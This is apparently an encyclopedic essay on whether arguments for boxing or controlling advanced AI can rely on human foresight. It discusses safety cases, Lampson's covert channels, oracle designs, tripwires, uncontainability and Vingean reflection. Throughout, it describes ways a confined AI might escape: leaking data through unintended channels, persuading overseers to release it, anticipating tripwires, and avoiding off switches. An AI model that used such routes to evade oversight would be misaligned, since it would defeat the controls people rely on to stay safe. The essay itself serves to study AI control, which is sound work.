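# Can safety arguments for confining or controlling AI rely on human foresight of a more capable system?

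## What confinement and control arguments assume about human foresight

AI confinement, also called boxing or containment, means limiting what an AI system can reach, read, send or act on so that it cannot do serious harm. The idea dates from at least the early 1970s, when computer scientists wanted to run programs they did not trust without letting them leak data. Since about 2010, philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to systems that might outperform people at most intellectual work, and AI companies now describe containment measures in their published safety policies.

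Someone has to decide whether the limits on a confined AI system are good enough, usually by reasoning from a list of ways things could go wrong. If the system knows more or reasons better than its assessors, the list may omit something the system could find. Researchers disagree about whether any safety argument can hold despite this gap in capability, and about which kinds can.

### Safety cases and four kinds of argument

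A developer defends a decision of this sort in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety case has four parts. The objectives state what counts as safe enough; in one illustrative sketch, the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who may use the system and with what safeguards. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

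Safety cases came out of industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had long meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push companies to think through the safety of their own systems. Safety cases have critics too, who say they can give false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows how well safety cases work.

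*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds and explains them with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument holds that the robber could not steal the diamond under any circumstances, because he is an infant who cannot walk yet. A control argument holds that he could steal it if he were free, but he is in jail. A trustworthiness argument holds that he could steal it but would not, because he is firmly committed to the law. In a deference argument, instead of assessing the robber herself, the owner hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. In the AI version, the manager is another AI system whose judgement people have reason to trust.

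Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four arguments in that order as systems improve. Inability arguments stop working early, because a system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities those arguments must rule out. Developers then have to rely more on control arguments, and confinement is the simplest form of control.

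### The completeness claim

Stripped down, an argument for confinement runs like this:

1. The system can cause the harm only by route A, route B or route C.
2. There is a block on each of these routes.
3. Each block will hold for as long as the system runs.
4. So the harm will not occur.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts premises 1 to 3 must accept the conclusion. Premises 2 and 3 concern particular things that engineers can inspect. For example, they can attack the block on route A, repair it and attack it again. Premise 1 is the completeness claim that the list contains every route to the harm. Tests on routes A, B and C provide no evidence about this claim, because their results would be the same if a route D were missing from the list.

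To show that the block on route A will hold, an engineer normally lists the ways it could fail and deals with each, so that list has to be complete too. Wording premise 1 so broadly that it cannot be false does not help much. "The system can cause harm only by having some effect outside its container" is close to true by definition, but the block then has to stop every such effect, and the argument depends entirely on premise 3.

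In Clymer and colleagues' template for a control argument, a red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists the strategies by which the system or its users could evade the restrictions, and then shows that those strategies fail. They write that "red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors," so they require only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the system and its users at finding strategies. The list may therefore have gaps, as long as the system will not find them either.

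This is a real improvement for systems of moderate ability. The red team has private knowledge of the countermeasures, can try again when an attack fails, and can use AI assistance. But Clymer and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to justify the premise that the red team is at least as good as the system at finding ways to evade the countermeasures. This problem arises for systems whose work people cannot reliably evaluate, since such a system might also produce evasion plans that no red team had considered. They suggest that a system busy with other work may not be able to spend enough computation on evasion to outdo a dedicated red team, but they say it is unclear how much this would help.

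Switching to another kind of argument does not always remove the reliance on foresight. One of their templates for trustworthiness has developers list the causes that could make many AI systems misbehave at once, then rule out each one. They call their list illustrative and likely incomplete. Inability arguments also start from a list, in this case of strategies, but a wide margin between what the system can do and what those strategies require can make up for gaps in the list. For example, developers can be confident that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, will not cause a catastrophe without listing every strategy, because it fails at tasks much easier than any plausible strategy would require.

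### Predicting, listing and bounding

"Foresight" can mean predicting which action the system will take, listing every action open to it, or showing that the outcome will stay within some limit whatever the system does. Writers on confinement often shift between these meanings. This matters because an argument may need only one of them.

A casual poker player with £20 in cash sits down against a professional at a table where nobody may bet more than the money in front of them. She cannot predict his bets. If she could, she could play as well as he does by copying her predictions. This is the reasoning behind Vinge's principle, that one cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do. She knows that he may fold, call or raise, but she cannot usefully list the bluffs and traps he could build from those moves over an evening. Yet before the first card is dealt, she knows that she will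 not lose more than £20 at that table. She would know this even if he were ten times better, because the limit comes from the rules about money and does not depend on his skill.

The example also shows how a bound can fail, because this one covers only the cash on the table. If the professional persuades her to withdraw another £200 from the cash machine, nobody has broken the rules and she may go home £220 poorer. The bound also assumes that she can lose money only through the betting. She can check this assumption without predicting how he will play, because it concerns the rules of a small and familiar game. A capability gap is therefore a strong reason to doubt arguments that rely on prediction, and usually a reason to doubt those that rely on listing. Arguments that rely on a bound can still work, as long as the bounded quantity is the one people care about.

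### "We know of no way out" and "there is no way out"

Suppose a team has searched for a month and found no way for a system to get out of its container. The search shows only that the team knows of no way out. The safety case depends on the stronger claim that there is no way out, or at least none that the system could use. To infer this from the search, the team must also assume that it would have found any way out that the system could find.

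That premise holds if the searchers can check every possibility. It is plausible if they are at least as good at searching as the system and have had at least as much time, which is the comparison a control argument makes with its red team. It is doubtful if the system reasons better than they do. A bound supports the stronger claim in a different way, because a rule or physical limit that excludes every way out also excludes those nobody has found.

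The same gap separates two uses of the word "impossible". *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that the word can mean either that something has been mathematically proved impossible from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". He admitted that all his own uses had been of the second kind.

Yudkowsky was arguing against pessimism, though, not overconfidence in containers. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he answers people who declare safe AI impossible by complaining that their claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. The same complaint applies to the claim that no escape is possible, which covers every plan a system might form, and to the claim that no container is possible, which covers every container people might build. Yampolskiy believes that people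 cannot fully control advanced AI, and says he is looking for a proof that it is impossible. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable. That is a fair point against anyone who takes a solution for granted, but not knowing of a proof is not by itself evidence that control will fail.

### What the main proposals assume

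*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), the paper that gave the problem its name, states the completeness claim almost explicitly. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups: storage that another program can read later, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and "covert channels", which are features of the machine that nobody intended for communication, such as the load that a program puts on the system. He wrote of these channels: "It is necessary to enumerate them all and then to block each one."

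He then conceded that there was unlikely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated six examples as sufficient for a plausibility argument because they covered the range of possibilities he had been able to think of. According to the acknowledgements, two of the six came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, including the subtlest, a covert channel through system load, which the list might otherwise have lacked.

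Lampson also described options that rely on bounds. Total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, requires no list of leaks, but he thought it quite impractical. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can instead limit how much information a covert channel carries, without knowing what the program would send. His scheme assumes that the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages the other programs, is trustworthy. It did not need to account for a capability gap, because the adversary in his note is an ordinary program with a human owner.

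Clymer and colleagues count a 2010 discussion by the philosopher David Chalmers among the early work on AI control. Chalmers considered what he called a leakproof singularity, in which people would create advanced AI inside a simulated world, observe it there, and release it only once they were satisfied that it was benign. He saw that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because people could not observe it without letting information out. What they observe can affect what they do, including whether they release the AI. To limit that influence, designers would also have to keep information from leaking in, so that the AI could not learn enough about people to manipulate them.

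The proposal therefore assumes that designers can tell which features of a simulated world would reveal their presence. Chalmers did not think they could do this with a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, and he expected one to get out if it wanted to. He still thought the method was worth using in the early stages, with less capable systems. His pessimism about the later stages rests on a plausible judgement, which he did not prove, about how well a superintelligence could model human psychology.

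Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* divides the problem the same way, into whether people can prevent the system from interacting with the world and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out. Stronger physical barriers address only the first.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the "oracle", an AI that does nothing except answer questions. The proposal assumes that the answers are the only way the oracle can affect the world, and that people can judge what will follow if they act on one. With a single yes-or-no question, this may be easy. The questioners can decide beforehand what they would do in response to each answer and check that both actions are acceptable, whatever the oracle's abilities or goals. Twenty such questions have 2<sup>20</sup> possible strings of answers, a little over a million, which is too many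 for people to think through one by one. A page of prose has far more possible versions. Restricting the oracle to fewer possible answers therefore strengthens the safety argument but makes the oracle less useful. The paper reports considerable challenges even with this narrow design.

Yudkowsky rejected the approach more broadly in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that keeping a thing inside boundaries works a lot better for boiling kettles than for minds faster and smarter than one's own, and that a powerful system that does not share human values is frightening even if it only wants to answer questions. The comparison works well against lists, because people know what steam does but not what a smarter mind would do. It has less force against the single yes-or-no question, because the safety of that arrangement does not depend on anticipating what the oracle will do.

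Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) groups these ideas under the term capability control, which means avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do rather than by shaping its goals. Each of his methods depends on people getting a different thing right. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* and the paper *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) later go through these methods and their weak points.

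| Method | How it limits the system | What people have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Little or no contact with the outside world | Which small interactions remain, and what they make possible |
| Incentives | Rewards that humans control | What the system values, and whether it trusts people to recognise success and pay |
| Stunting | Inferior hardware or restricted information | How much the system can work out from what it still has |
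| Tripwires | Automatic shutdown when the system crosses a set boundary | Which signs come before harm, and whether the system knows about the test |

Stunting is the hardest of these to defend when the system is more capable than the people controlling it. A strong system may infer a great deal from little information, so people who judge some information harmless are guessing about inferences they might be unable to draw themselves. Tripwires require less foresight in one respect, because a trigger set at a threshold on some measurable quantity works even if nobody understands why the system reached it, provided that harm cannot occur while the quantity is below the threshold.

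Few of these writers see capability control as a lasting answer. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such methods are temporary at best. John Danaher, explaining Bostrom's chapter in an essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, stresses that people have to put the controls in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they may be unable to constrain it at all. They therefore also have to predict when a system will reach that point. *Superintelligence 13* is a little more hopeful. It says that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only stall a superintelligence, but that a controlled system could be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

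Other readers doubt that the problem is so hard. Brian Clegg, in a review that the same guide quotes, felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Cutting the power is an excellent way to limit a system, since no program runs without electricity, however intelligent. But it works only if people notice the trouble in time and are still willing to act, and if no copy of the system is running somewhere else.

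In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) similarly caution against taking reassurance from an off switch, since a system that understands its situation may find ways to avoid it. They are concerned with testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, before anyone knows what the system can do or what its goals are. They specify that a container should remain secure even if the system inside turns out to be significantly more intelligent than anticipated.

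To meet that requirement, they propose defence in depth rather than a complete list of flaws. Several layers give overlapping protection, and detectors alert the developers to a breach so that they can shut the system down before it gets further. They think no existing mechanism is enough on its own, but that layers of them could provide considerable protection. This is a sensible response to an incomplete list, because if one layer has an unlisted flaw, the others may still contain the system. It assumes that the layers do not share a weakness and that the developers will recognise a breach. Both assumptions are weaker if the ability that lets the system find the flaw in one layer also lets it find the flaw in the next.

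Babcock and colleagues also point out that the plan is circular. How strict the container should be depends on how intelligent the developers think the system is. Past some level of intelligence, they should not hold two-way conversations with it, and past a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. But testing is the main way to learn how intelligent a system is, and the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Developers therefore need a rough bound on the system's ability before they have measured it.

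Company policies are not yet detailed enough for anyone to check such assumptions closely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' published plans for managing severe risks, describes containment as largely information security, which controls who can access the model. It adds containment of the AI agent itself for cases where people might lose control of it. The AI company Anthropic scored 50% on how precisely its policy defines containment measures. The policy gave specific requirements in six categories for a lower security level, but the reviewers found mostly high-level outcomes and examples for the higher level, which applied to Anthropic's latest models at the time. An assessor who has only examples of containment measures cannot establish that every known route is blocked, let alone assess unknown ones.

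## Why a weaker mind may be unable to list a stronger one's options

Gaps in a list of escape routes would matter less if assessors could predict what a more capable system would do. Vinge's principle is a reason to think they cannot. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. An author can tell readers that a character is brilliant, but the author still has to think up the character's plans.

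### The argument from Deep Blue

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, whose AI articles Yudkowsky mostly wrote, uses the same reasoning as the poker example. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play just as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all.

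A team that wants a program to play better than the team's members can must therefore give up predicting the program's moves. Arbital limits this principle to games too complicated for perfect play, because in a simple game people may already know the best moves, and no opponent can improve on them. The entry also limits the principle to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue could run it to see which move it picks.

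A reader commenting on the entry asked whether someone could do Deep Blue's calculations by hand. A person could in theory, but Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position a minute without sleeping would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work. The reader concluded that the principle applies to such machines only under a time limit. That correction is fair, but it barely weakens the argument, because assessors always work under a time limit.

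*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the chess example into a general proof by contradiction. It defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If somebody could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions, even if they know its ultimate goals.

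If making the same decisions is all it takes to be equally smart, Yampolskiy's proof shows that nobody can predict a superintelligence "precisely and consistently". But one wrong prediction is enough to make that true. A beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a piece, and the proof allows that people could often predict a superintelligence too. It doesn't show how many decisions will surprise people, or whether the surprising ones will be dangerous. To support his conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible, Yampolskiy would also need to show that surprising actions can always lead to harm, and the poker table with a £20 limit suggests that sometimes they can't.

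*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* criticises earlier arguments of this kind as brief and informal, and offers a version in which unpredictability is a matter of degree. An agent acts well in a complicated environment only if it has a good model of that environment, so a more intelligent agent will generally have a better model. To predict the agent's actions, an observer has to capture the model that produces them. This gets harder as the model improves, and an observer whose own model is much worse will fail. The paper argues that a weaker observer is unlikely to make up for this with a simpler or faster method of computing, because more intelligent agents will usually have faced more pressure to be efficient, and artificial networks already run much faster than brains.

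This version is more useful to an assessor because it describes a difficulty that grows with the capability gap. Its weakness is that it assumes one agent's model is better than another's in every respect. A security engineer may understand her own building better than the system she is confining does, even if the system understands the world better overall. She keeps that advantage only while the system has little opportunity to learn about the building.

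### What remains predictable

Neither version rules out statistical prediction, and Yampolskiy himself says that people may still do better than chance. A forecast can also be reliable without being very informative. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, so someone who gives each a 5% chance will never be overconfident but will have no idea which move White will play.

An onlooker can also still predict the final outcome, and this gets easier as the player gets stronger. As a chess program improves, the onlooker becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

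In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that he cannot predict Kasparov's chess moves. He is too weak a player to guess different moves for Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. But he does predict that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster, and a loss would count against that prediction, so calling Kasparov brilliant does more than hide ignorance. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns, but she knows where the car will end up. She only needs to know that her friend wants to get her there and is able to.

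A commenter in a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, objected that coins behave in the same way, though they have no intelligence. Nobody can predict one toss, but everybody can predict that about half of a thousand tosses will come up heads. Another reader, in the comments on *Belief in Intelligence* itself, had an answer to this kind of objection. You can work out where a pinball will finish if you know the odds at every bounce, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to work out who will win the chess game.

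Suppose a chess program picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would give to Kasparov's moves. Your forecast for its next move is then the same as your forecast for his. But you should expect the program to lose, because it will sooner or later pick a blunder to which you gave a small chance. You don't expect the same of Kasparov because you know he is trying to win.

An assessor who knows what a system is trying to do can therefore predict much of the result. But a control argument cannot depend on this knowledge, because it is supposed to hold whatever the system's aims are. And if the system did aim to escape, greater capability would make an assessor more confident that it would succeed, unless the container left it no way out.

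Yampolskiy also collects broader predictions about superintelligence. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought economic theory could partly predict how competing systems would behave. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Broad predictions like these can succeed where detailed ones fail. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that a simplified model could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some systems whose details can only be worked out by running them. "No data will leave this building" is also a broad prediction, and a safety case may need nothing more detailed. But it has to be justified separately, because a prediction about how a superintelligence would spread through space doesn't show that a particular building can contain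 its data.

### Options that nobody has in mind

A chess player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still list every legal move, including the one it will make. Outside chess, she may be unable to list every option. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when observers cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind, so it may use one they never considered.

The classic reason people may be unable to list a system's options is that the system is more intelligent than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a system less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among possibilities they find hard to explore. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how the researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a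 regular signal. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to designs and keeps the ones that score best. This one produced a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

The algorithm had no understanding of radio. It tried designs on real hardware, which had properties that its users had not thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features people considered important. So an incomplete list can cause trouble well before any system is smarter than the people assessing it.

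In the strong form of uncontainability, observers would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool her house. She would understand a proposal to run water from the river through the rooms. But if a visitor from the future showed her a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining it, she would have no reason to think it would cool anything, because she lacks facts such as how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. She could even draw the same sketch by accident and learn nothing from it.

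The difference between ordinary and strong uncontainability matters when people must approve a system's plans before it acts. Under ordinary uncontainability, reviewers who would never have thought of a dangerous plan may still see the danger when they read it, but under strong uncontainability they may read the whole plan and find nothing wrong. They could refuse every plan they do not fully understand, but they would then lose most of what a more capable system could offer. Even then, they could approve a dangerous plan because they wrongly believed they understood it.

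### Tic-tac-toe and the room around it

Any mind, however capable, can be contained in some domains. In tic-tac-toe, players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, and a person can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon. Even the most intelligent opponent imaginable can do no better than draw against that person. People can foresee a stronger player's options here because they have already searched the whole game.

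A rich domain lacks this kind of security because people cannot search it fully or use its known rules to rule out the outcomes they care about. Chess on paper is only partly rich. Nobody can search it all, but its rules exclude some outcomes, such as a player gaining a second king through legal moves.

In a real chess game, though, the players can affect more than the board. One of them could distract the other, bribe the referee or move a piece while nobody was looking. Arbital makes the same point about tic-tac-toe. Suppose a program could get a message out of its computer and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. Its options would have included real-world actions all along, and perfect knowledge of the nine squares would not have revealed them.

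To contain an agent by foresight, people must therefore have fully searched the game it plays and be assured that it can affect nothing outside that game. Showing that a program cannot win at tic-tac-toe meets only the first requirement. The second involves computers, buildings and people, which are much harder to search than a grid, so a narrow task does not by itself make a system containable.

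### Can the past tell us how much we are missing?

Yampolskiy quotes two arguments from Arbital for expecting strong uncontainability. The first concerns domains that people only partly understand, such as human psychology. It is very complicated, with many unmapped pathways, and the ways people have already found to exploit it often came as a surprise, so more surprises are likely. This argument is good for any container that relies on a human guard, but weaker for one that relies on a simple physical barrier.

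The second argument generalizes from history. People in the 10th century could not have confined people from the 20th, even though both had much the same brains. Every earlier generation was wrong about the limits of what is possible, so it would be odd if the present one were right.

History supports this less firmly than it seems to. A thousand years of experiments separate those two centuries, and a confined system cannot build laboratories and run them for centuries, though it may start with everything people have written about the results. The historical argument also leaves out the beliefs that lasted. A 10th-century merchant who was certain that nobody would ever divide seven coins into two equal piles of whole coins would still be right today, because his certainty came from arithmetic and did not depend on what he could imagine people doing. The record shows that people are bad at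 ruling out inventions, but not that every kind of limit can eventually be overcome.

The arguments on the other side use limits of the second kind. Chemists have measured the rules of their subject very precisely and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules. They can therefore be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The claim has to specify the means as well as the result, because physicists have turned lead into gold in particle accelerators, though only in minute amounts. A safety case that relied on this claim would also have to show that the system had no accelerator.

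The other argument appeals to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe. If faster-than-light travel were possible, other civilisations could have reached us more easily, and their absence would be even harder to explain. This is some reason to think that even the most advanced agents cannot travel faster than light. Arbital calls this weak evidence, and it is weaker still for confinement, because an AI system would not need to travel faster than light to escape a data centre.

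Yampolskiy presents both as arguments against unpredictability. They do not help anyone predict an action, but they do set limits on what any action could achieve, which is more useful to a safety case. People can set such limits most confidently in the simplest domains, but a useful AI system will usually have to work with people, which is not a simple domain.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and the ants

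Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that superintelligent machines might carry out plans "beyond both the experience and imagination of the programmers". Yudkowsky and Soares brought the idea to a much wider audience with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their chapter on a conflict between people and a superintelligence is titled "We'd Lose". On its companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to counter or contain such a system "a dicey affair".

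*The Problem*, a February 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar case. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at MIRI, reviewed the essay, but it was written independently of the book. *The Problem* argues that people could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack from a superintelligence and still have foreseen only a small fraction of those possible. As a lower bound on a superintelligence's abilities, it describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people. Such a nation would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that having to run physical experiments would slow the nation down, but expects it to find ways to need fewer of them.

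There seems to be a tension between saying that nobody can imagine what a superintelligence would do and being confident about the result. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that the book presents loss of control as the one easy call to make, even though future capabilities are hard to picture. Vingean uncertainty resolves part of the tension, since a chess player can expect to lose to Deep Blue without knowing how. But that player knows Deep Blue is built to win. To be as confident about an AI whose goals nobody knows, MIRI needs a further premise, that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer people in the way. That premise does not follow from the limits of human imagination, so readers can accept those limits and still doubt it.

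Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would probably have options that don't fit our concepts well. He cannot give an example, because any option he could describe would be one that humans can think of. So he illustrates the problem with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

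In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they build vast anteater farms to kill more of them. Some ants die in the process. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, such as steering an ant away from its colony. When a fungus infects the colonies, the humans know how to make a treatment but are not allowed to use it, and many colonies die. Conitzer adds that the rule might not even keep the ants safe, since humans could steer them towards anteaters. The ants could recognise that action without knowing the reason for it.

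The gap between ants and humans is wider than the gap between the 11th-century householder and an engineer. With time and a patient teacher, the householder could learn how an air conditioner works, but no ant could. If the gap between people and a superintelligence is like the householder's, people can narrow it by studying, though a system they do not trust would make a poor teacher. If it is like the ants', studying will not help. Nobody knows which comparison is closer. Conitzer suspects that many people who work on alignment have a smaller gap in mind, and he grants that the analogy is flawed in several ways.

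### Three complaints about the argument

Critics of the book say its claims are hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book with such a title should be full of evidence but is not. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven and says it leaves questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity.

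The complaint applies to one form of the argument. If someone answers every proposed safeguard with "it would think of something", no safeguard could ever count against the claim. Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov does not have this fault, because Kasparov could lose. The claim that a particular system is uncontainable in a particular domain can also be tested. People can list every strategy they can think of, run the system on a harmless version of the task, and see whether it does anything that is not on the list. Nobody can run this test on a system that does not exist yet, which is equally a problem for someone who predicts that the future system will stay in its box.

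A second objection is that the argument proves too much. If a gap in ability made safety impossible, people couldn't safely ride with drivers who know the city better than they do, and prisons couldn't hold inmates cleverer than their guards. The best reply is to concede that safety is sometimes possible despite the gap. Arbital explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Even MIRI accepts that a superintelligence buried deep underground, with no network connection or human contact, could do no harm, though it objects that such a system would be useless. The argument therefore counts only against containers that let enough through to be useful and whose safety depends on somebody having thought of everything that could come out.

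The third complaint is that the argument uses ignorance as evidence. If we cannot list the ways out, it does not follow that one exists, just as a failed search does not imply that there is none. MIRI addresses the opposite mistake. It argues that not knowing what a superintelligence would do does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, any more than having two possible results gives a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning. That is true, but lottery odds come from counting the tickets, and nobody has counted the possible actions of an AI system.

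The complaint matters less for a safety case than for a forecast, because in a safety case the developer bears the burden of proof. An assessor can reject the list because nobody can vouch for it, without believing that an escape route exists.

Lists of possible problems are still worth making. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* argues that people have a duty to look for problems in advance, even though they may miss some. Some problems would appear only after a system passed a certain level of ability, so developers who waited to observe them would find out too late. A reader replied that many of the supposed problems lack an explicit model, and that nobody, for example, had clearly described a situation in which poor understanding of self-referential reasoning leads to disaster. Assessors can reasonably ask for such a model for any problem on a list, but they cannot do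 so for problems missing from it.

### Trusting a design without predicting it

Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would play against Kasparov, but they were right to believe that it would try to win. Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that they knew how it searched through possible moves and replies, and could see that this search was aimed at winning. Vingean reflection means coming to trust a design in this way, without being able to predict its actions.

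Researchers at MIRI studied this problem mainly for AI systems that build more capable successors. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the first system cannot just check what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It has to reason in general terms, proving something like "for every action *b*, if the successor does *b*, then *b* is safe" instead of "the successor will do *b*, and *b* is safe". This way, it never has to identify the particular action. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper on the subject, says that the standard model of a rational agent, one that maximises expected utility, does not capture this restriction on how the first system can reason.

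Formal logic captures it better, but has a problem of its own. Suppose that the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. To trust it, the first system has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logic, it must therefore accept the following for every statement *φ*:

If this logic proves *φ*, then *φ* is true.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove "if *φ* is provable in this system, then *φ* is true" only for statements *φ* that it can already prove. If it could prove this for every *φ*, it could prove every *φ*, including false ones. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling agents* describes how it arises in a chain of AI systems, where each system builds the next and needs to know that its successor's goals have not drifted.

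Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in simplified models. Another approach uses reflective oracles, mathematical devices that let agents reason about agents like themselves. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with this research, explains that they do not solve the problem because they assume a computation can look ahead to the output of any other computation, including itself, which makes trust easy. According to the MATS profile *Abram Demski*, Demski, who works on these questions, now models human progress and AI progress as two separate reasoners with limited powers and asks when the first should trust the second. The research has not yet produced advice for engineers who build language models, but it may if it goes well.

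Even a complete theory would need a design to work on. Deep Blue's programmers could read its goal in the code because they had put it there. MIRI describes modern AI systems as "grown" rather than designed. Engineers choose the training method and the data, and training then sets billions of numbers that no one can read as a plan or a goal. MIRI quotes researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in June 2024 that nobody really understood how these networks work. Those remarks are more than two years old, but nobody can yet inspect a large network and check its goal as Deep Blue's programmers could. Knowing the training goal is a poor substitute, because a network may learn a different goal that also scored well in training.

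For a trained network, then, Vingean reflection offers little reason to trust the system itself. It may be more useful for the container, which people still design and can read. If an engineer checks that a device lets through only one yes-or-no answer a day, whatever the network computes, she has justified a claim about every possible action without predicting any of them. Her claim still depends on an accurate description of the device, and the people who built the oscillator were mistaken about what was on their circuit board.

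## Limits on knowledge that bind any system

A confined system that gives one yes-or-no answer a day sends out at most one bit of information a day through its answers. Sending an incompressible one-gigabyte file this way would take about 22 million years, however clever the system is. A 128-bit encryption key would take only about four months, so the designers still have to decide which secrets matter.

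Several writers have proposed other limits that greater intelligence could not overcome, based on physics, the unpredictability of the world and the time that experiments take. Some of these limits would hold for any mind, but others depend on what people have managed to do so far.

### Chaos and the pinball

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no real mind could do this, even with unlimited memory and computing power, because of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties about the present grow exponentially and soon become large uncertainties about the future. After about ten days, for example, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

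Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 cm wide. Imagine two balls travelling side by side towards a disc, a tiny distance *d* apart. The disc is curved, so they strike it at slightly different angles, and their paths then diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. When they reach the next disc, the distance between them is at least:

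(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = (2 × 5 / 2) × *d* = 5*d*

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Suppose it starts at 10<sup>-10</sup> m, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or roughly 244 million, to about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the disc might miss it completely.

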